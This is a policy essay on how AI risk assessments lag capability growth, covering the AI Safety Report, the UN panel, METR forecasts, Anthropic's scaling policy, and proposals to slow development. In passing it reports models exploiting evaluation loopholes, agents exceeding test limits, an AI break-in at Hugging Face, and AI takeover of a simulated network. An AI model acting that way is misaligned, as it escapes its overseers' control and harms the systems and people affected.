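Leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for the AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it, and AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the report. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second, at 220 pages, on 3 February 2026.

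According to Bengio and colleagues, a team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists review early drafts on their own subjects. The team then sends a combined draft for comment to three groups: a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept, so no government or company can veto a sentence.

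The AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to take part. Both China and the European Union nominated members of its panel. The United States did not back the 2026 edition and is not on the list of nominating countries. American academics still helped to write the edition and American companies reviewed it, so it had American expertise. But the lack of US government endorsement is a real loss, because that government has leverage over the leading developers.

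An assessment can correct the impression that a single study leaves. METR's first trial with software developers found that AI slowed them down, but Bengio and colleagues set it beside many studies that found gains, and call the overall evidence inconclusive. They also record how far experts disagree. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts put the chance that six years of AI advances would soon happen in two at 20%, while generalist forecasters with strong records put it at 8%.

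### How the February figures had aged by November

Comparing the Safety Report's time-horizon figures with later ones is the clearest way to measure the report's delay. The comparison uses two success standards, which have to stay separate. The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview below comes from the reading of METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Measure | Safety Report, February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
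| --- | --- | --- |
| Task length at 80% success | 30 minutes | About 4 hours (Mythos Preview, spring) |
| Task length at 50% success | Just over 2 hours | Up to 27 hours (November, on harder tasks) |
| Doubling time | 7 months (80% success) | 3.6 months (METR's headline trend) |

Bengio and colleagues projected that AI would complete software tasks of several hours with 80% reliability by 2027, and tasks of several days by 2030, if the length of such tasks (the 80% horizon) kept doubling every seven months. Two months after they published, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which reached the first milestone about a year early. Going from four hours to a 40-hour working week takes 3.3 doublings. That would take until early 2028 at the seven-month pace, or until spring 2027 if the 80% horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. These dates are rough because estimates vary a lot from model to model.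 Two months before Mythos Preview, METR had put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at little more than an hour.

The 50% figure was out of date when the Safety Report appeared. It matches METR's original estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A month before the report came out, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with a METR researcher, discussed an estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR raised this estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes on 29 January, too late for a report due five days later.

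The outdated starting point caused more of the error than the slow doubling time. Bengio and colleagues made no projection at 50% success, but a reader in February could have taken their two-hour figure, applied a seven-month doubling time and expected about six hours by November. The same doubling time gives about 17 hours if applied from Opus 4.5's release, using its revised horizon. METR found up to 27 hours. The outdated figure therefore made the estimate too low by a factor of about three, and the slow doubling time by a further factor of about 1.5.

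A METR researcher's forecast from the same winter, discussed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, points the same way. It started from about five hours in January and predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026. The forecast soon seemed too low but now looks quite good, though the comparison is loose because METR has since changed its tasks.

AI progress in mathematics was even faster. Bengio and colleagues cited a survey in which experts gave even odds that AI would score 75% on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by 2030. In July 2026, the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported a top score of 88%. The two sets of problems may not match exactly, but the UN figure covers the benchmark's first three levels of difficulty, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the result.

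The Safety Report's warnings have held up much better than its numbers. Bengio and colleagues cautioned that METR's tasks are tidier than real work and so may overstate progress. Company data published since then support this. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The essay adjusts the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Both are below the 30 minutes that the Safety Report gave for benchmark tasks.

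Bengio and colleagues also warned that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations, five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. They listed AI's help with AI research as something that could speed up progress dramatically, and METR later judged that this was happening to some degree at Anthropic. The report was a good guide for governments to what they should worry about, but not to how much time they had.

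### Interim updates and a narrower scope

Planning for the second edition ran from February to July 2025, which left about seven months for writing, review and publication. In seven months, a measure that doubles every 3.6 months grows almost fourfold.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single annual report could capture the pace of change, so they introduced shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, on capabilities and what they mean for risk, came out on 15 October 2025. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November.

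There seem to have been no more key updates since. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), a web page the department revised in June 2026, still lists only two. Both came out in the four months before the new edition, when readers were about to get a full revision. An update would have been more useful in May 2026, after Mythos Preview, or in August, after the summer's incidents.

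The second edition also covers fewer subjects than the first, so there is less to keep current. It concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable models, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which Bengio and colleagues expected the UN panel to cover.

Their third change was to add forecasts and four scenarios for 2030, which they developed with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Scenarios go out of date more slowly than a single projection, but these range from a plateau to rapid acceleration, and the writers found little agreement among experts about which is most likely. Because the range is so wide, the scenarios are hard to prove wrong and give a finance ministry or a regulator little to plan around.

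### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, a single UN General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments. Fudan University describes the two as complementary, with the panel supplying evidence and governments discussing policy at the Dialogue.

The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

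The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and all 193 UN member states received it before the first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report covers seven areas, including health, education, jobs, human rights, child safety and security. The panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects, and its next annual report will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

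The panel's main advantage is its reach. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Most of these countries have no equivalent of Britain's AISI to tell them what a new model can do. Testers in London or San Francisco may also miss problems that these countries face. The panel notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text, and that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might go through mobile money services in local languages.

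According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa said the panel was cautious and required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. Consensus makes a finding harder for a sceptical government to dismiss, but requiring it makes the newest evidence harder to include, because few people have had time to check it. For example, the panel cited a study in which task lengths doubled every four to seven months, although METR had already published an estimated doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024.

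Like the AI Safety Report, the UN panel aims to inform policy without prescribing it, but some of what it writes amounts to advice. For example, it says that closing the gaps it describes "requires sustained investment" in governments' ability to evaluate AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was free to give advice, told governments "Do not wait" at the launch, in remarks published by the United Nations (2026).

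Agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than it might seem. Bengio leads both, two UN panel members (Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf) were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and both groups draw on much of the same research.

### A comparison with the climate panel

The best-known scientific assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. It differs from both AI bodies mainly in its speed and in the power it gives governments.

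| | Safety Report | UN AI panel | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main reports | January 2025 and February 2026 | July 2026, then yearly | Synthesis reports in 2007, 2014 and 2023 |
| In between | Two Key Updates in 2025 | Thematic briefs | Special reports |
| Governments' role | Nominate reviewers | Created the panel and receive its reports | Approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
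| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |

The IPCC published its latest synthesis report in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, whose time horizon METR estimates at three and a half minutes. If an AI panel worked on the IPCC's schedule, GPT-4 could still be the newest model in its current report.

The IPCC can work slowly because its central findings last. Most of what it concluded about warming in 2014 is still true, and new measurements usually refine it. The slow process lets delegates from almost every country approve the summary sentence by sentence, with scientists present to stop changes that contradict the research. This makes it awkward for a government to call the science unsettled soon after approving the text.

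The IPCC's approval procedure would be a poor choice for AI assessments at present. The IPCC usually works by consensus, so one determined government can delay or soften a sentence. The United States did not nominate a reviewer for the latest Safety Report, and requiring its approval might have prevented the report from being published. The AI bodies forgo the political commitment that government approval brings, but they retain a weaker kind of legitimacy from the range of countries involved and from open review.

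The Safety Report's 50% figure was about six months old even though no government had to approve the report, so less government involvement would not have made it much more current. Most of the delay came from producing one long document with one publication date. The report could separate the numbers that change every few weeks from the judgements that last for years. Reviewers would agree once a year on which measures to use and how to interpret them, and a small team would publish new values every month. Key Updates and thematic briefs could cover events not reflected in the numbers.

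### Evidence that companies choose to publish

Some evidence never reaches the writers, a problem that faster publication would not solve. The UN panel observes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, despite some legal duties to disclose. The companies being evaluated also design most of the safety tests.

Bengio and colleagues also depend on what AI companies disclose. Their finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks rests on security analyses by AI companies, which can see how people use their models. These analyses are valuable, but the companies decide which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot count the rest. Most developers also do not track or disclose whether a model saw the test questions during training.

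The resulting gap can be large, as it was in the summer of 2026. In its assessment published on 1 July, the UN panel wrote that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions was accumulating. By then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had already exceeded the limits set for them during tests. The panel could not have included these incidents, however quickly it worked, because the companies themselves had not yet understood them.

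The new reporting laws could help with incidents that companies do know about. The EU's AI Office and the states of California and New York will hold confidential reports that neither assessment can cite, but these regulators could give both bodies anonymised accounts of incidents and internal test results. The assessments would then cover some of what companies must tell regulators, as well as what they choose to publish. Neither body has the power to demand this information, so the regulators would have to offer it, and some would first need their legislatures to relax the confidentiality rules.

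## Acting before the evidence is complete: if-then commitments, slower development and resilience

Faster publication and wider disclosure would shorten the delay in getting evidence, but decision-makers would still be judging models that are weeks or months old. Other measures are meant to make the remaining delay less dangerous. Companies can promise in advance what they will do if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, or they can improve their models more slowly. Governments and other organisations can also strengthen society's defences without knowing which model will cause trouble.

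### Promises made before the test

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure if testers find that a model has a specific capability. For example, a company might promise to guard a model's weights more closely if the model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

In 2023, METR proposed safety policies built on if-then commitments, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. Four more joined later, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies by December 2025. In most of them, the company describes a dangerous level of capability, tests whether its models are approaching it, and says which protections against theft and misuse it will add if they are. Nine of the twelve include conditions for holding back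 a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

Most thresholds are descriptions rather than test scores. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline matters because if a company compared each model only with the previous one, a long series of small improvements might never reach the threshold.

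In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky defended these policies even though many were vague and gave little justification. He compared them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. Proper research on AI risks could take decades to mature, and he argued in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) that by then the danger might already be too high. He wanted critics to judge a policy less by its rigour and more by how often the company revised it. That is sensible for tests, which need constant revision, but a company that can revise a promise at any time can also do so when keeping it becomes expensive.

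### What "cannot rule out" changes

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called ASL-3, which it was using for the first time. Its tests could not rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not shown that the model could. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said its modelling suggested that someone might be able to make a virus like the one that causes COVID, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Bengio and colleagues report that other companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025 for the same reason.

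These decisions reversed the usual burden of proof. Normally, someone who wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough without the safeguards, and an unclear test result counts against the developer.

Active Site's laboratory trial, which gave novices Opus 4 among other models, shows how much the choice of rule matters. The trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure, so it would not have justified safeguards under a rule that required proof of danger. But its data were compatible with AI multiplying success on a typical task by as much as 2.6, so someone who required proof of safety could reasonably have kept the safeguards.

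The rule suits measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that filters for dangerous biology questions cost $50 million a year and that an AI-assisted outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage. The filters are worth having if they reduce the yearly chance of an outbreak by more than one in 20,000. No existing test could rule out a risk that small, so it makes sense to install the filters without waiting for proof. A halt to development that cost $50 billion a year would have to reduce the chance by more than one in 20, and uncertainty alone would be a weak argument for it.

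A company also decides for itself whether it has ruled out the need for stronger protections. Anthropic said it had done so for Opus 4, which it concluded did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4. In 2023, it had promised to define that level, including tests for warning signs, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete found that when Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

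### How early the trigger has to be

An if-then commitment can fail even if the company keeps it, because safeguards take time to install. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to put a safeguard in place. In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger just after a test. The company finds out three months later and needs another six to install the safeguard, so the model goes nine months without it.

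If the capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7, in those nine months. The trigger therefore has to be about 5.7 times lower than the dangerous level. If, for illustration, a time horizon of 40 hours were dangerous, the company would have to start work when the time horizon reached about seven hours.

| Time between tests | Time to install the safeguard | Doubling time | How far below the dangerous level the trigger must be |
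| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3.6 months | 5.7 times |
| 3 months | 6 months | 7 months | 2.4 times |
| 1 month | 6 months | 3.6 months | 3.8 times |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| 3 months | None (already built) | 3.6 months | 1.8 times |

Building the safeguard in advance helps more than testing every month. It also costs less than it may seem, because a company that expects to cross the threshold within a year will need the safeguard anyway.

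The calculation assumes steady growth, but capabilities sometimes jump. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A jump of that size would use up seven of the nine months of warning. The trigger has to be lower still if the test can understate what a model can do. In biology there may be no measure that doubles at a steady rate, so a company may have to rely on judgement instead of calculating the margin.

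### Companies rewrite their promises

Anthropic's original policy implied that it would pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It dropped this in version 3 of the policy in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic has ditched its core AI safety promise* quotes Kaplan explaining that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

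Version 3 has no automatic pause. Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap, which it can change, and a risk report every three to six months. It also lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but doesn't promise to adopt all of them on its own. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, supported the change and now thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake.

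The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly but says that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes later agreements harder. Anthropic may well be right about its competitors, but competition was already well known in 2023, and a promise to pause is worth little if it lapses as soon as a rival keeps going.

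### Had Anthropic crossed its own line?

A dispute in November 2026 was about a threshold that Anthropic had kept. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal. In August it said it did not believe it had reached that point.

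According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee describing her colleagues' review, then wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He did not say whether the company had crossed the threshold, but promised a report on where it stood, according to ETV Bharat.

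The answer depends on how "two years in one" is interpreted. If any doubling counts, METR's central estimate is right at the threshold. If AI has to cause the whole doubling, Anthropic may be just short of it, because METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would make AI's own contribution a factor of about 1.8. METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, and someone could argue that progress on other work has been slower.

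METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can rule out that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company should act as if it had, by the standard it applied to Opus 4. A better trigger would specify the measure, the baseline period, who decides, and what happens when the uncertainty range includes the threshold. The EU's Code of Practice already asks signatories to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that their models have not reached.

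### Slowing down so that evidence can catch up

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also worried by the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a more capable group of agents with similar flaws might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

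In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei would prefer regulation that covers every American frontier company, but laws take time, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

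*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block unsafe models. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

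Slower development helps every other remedy. Growth during an evidence delay depends on the length of the delay, L, divided by the doubling time, T, so doubling T has the same effect as halving L. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2 would do as much as making every tester, regulator and legislature twice as fast.

A one-off delay does much less, because it postpones the next model without changing the trend afterwards. METR can evaluate a model in six weeks, but AISI could not build another network like Zero Energy in that time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for tests and some repairs. It would slow progress only if the newest models contribute a lot to research, which is also when a speed limit matters most.

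### The antitrust problem

American competition law generally prohibits rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a waiver that would let AI companies discuss limits on the pace of development. Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of Amodei's idea within hours.

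Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that they called the leaders' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement among competitors. The case looks weak if it rests only on public statements, since supporting an idea is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. Even so, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the details a real agreement would need.

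Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks. In a US Chamber of Commerce survey published in November, most antitrust experts who answered also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that limited the pace of AI development equally for all companies would largely avoid the problem, because companies could obey it without agreeing on anything among themselves.

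### Objections to slowing down

One objection is that Anthropic would benefit. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company gains when the state forces its rivals to accept costs it has already accepted. It also notes that Amodei does not explain how he reached his forecast of six to twelve months. Nothing published since confirms the forecast. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network, but that network was small and had no active defenders.

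Anthropic's motives matter less than the design of the rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that heavy burdens would keep newcomers out. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable models would spare most newcomers. So far, slowing down has probably put Anthropic at some disadvantage. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks while Anthropic was delaying its next model.

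Others think the plan is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says the proposed waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so their review might only give companies a "stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to deciding model by model, but it applies less to a fixed waiting period, which does not depend on test results.

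Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei takes nearly the opposite position in his second essay, where he says that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic's lobbying on the next bill will show which position it holds.

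A limit on using AI for research is difficult to verify because it concerns what happens inside a company. An inspector can count chips in a data centre, but cannot tell from outside whether agents there are designing the next model or writing software for customers. Amodei therefore puts embedded evaluators first. In the United States, a law could require companies to admit them, but China would have to agree to inspections, or other countries would have to rely on much weaker evidence. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though it says political will might change dramatically as AI's effects grow.

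Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so American companies could not slow down alone for that long without losing the lead. He hopes to widen it by restricting chip exports and preventing the theft of models, but the restrictions may make China less willing to cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

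Slower progress would also delay benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take this delay seriously but note that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking governments to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They recommend preparing the option now, through measures that would do little harm if the risk proved overblown. That seems right, because a government that waits until it needs a slowdown would have no way to check whether companies were complying.

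### What governments and companies have agreed to

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown. On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new legal duties. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but does not limit development.

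Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, committing to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The promise to share alerts is the more useful commitment, because Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

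According to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His appeal is not binding.

### Preparing society instead of the model

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay from November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want governments to reform their institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change.

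Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in 2025 in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, which distinguished between inventing AI methods, building them into products and getting people to adopt those products. The last step is slow, so they expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They warned that drastic measures designed to control a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a powerful but ordinary technology. The 2026 essay takes the prospect of AI automating AI research more seriously, but does not assume that this leads to superintelligence.

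Resilience depends less on fast evidence than any other remedy does, because the same defence works against many threats. A hospital that keeps offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used GPT-6, an open Chinese model or no AI. A bank that calls customers back before large transfers can stop a scammer with a cloned voice without knowing which model produced it. These defences also work against models whose weights anyone can download. Neither an if-then commitment nor a later change of policy can recall those weights.

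The approach works best against frequent, moderate harms, such as fraud, fake images and attacks on poorly protected networks, because each case does limited damage and organisations can learn from it before the next. If adoption really is slow, slower development would also sacrifice less than its critics fear, since hospitals and companies would still have years of work to do with existing models.

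However, organisations that are slow to adopt AI are probably also slow to adopt defences against it, which weakens the argument. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, without a procurement process or staff training. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over Zero Energy in about 15 hours, while many organisations need weeks to install a security update.

A fast and severe harm would defeat defences that depend on people noticing it and responding. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally quick. An engineered virus could spread around the world in much less time. An attack that disabled communications and payments would also deprive responders of systems they need.

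Some defences work even against a fast attack because they are in place beforehand. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, governments can stockpile protective equipment, and power stations can keep manual controls. These measures take years to put in place, so governments have to pay for them before anyone can show that a particular model makes them necessary.
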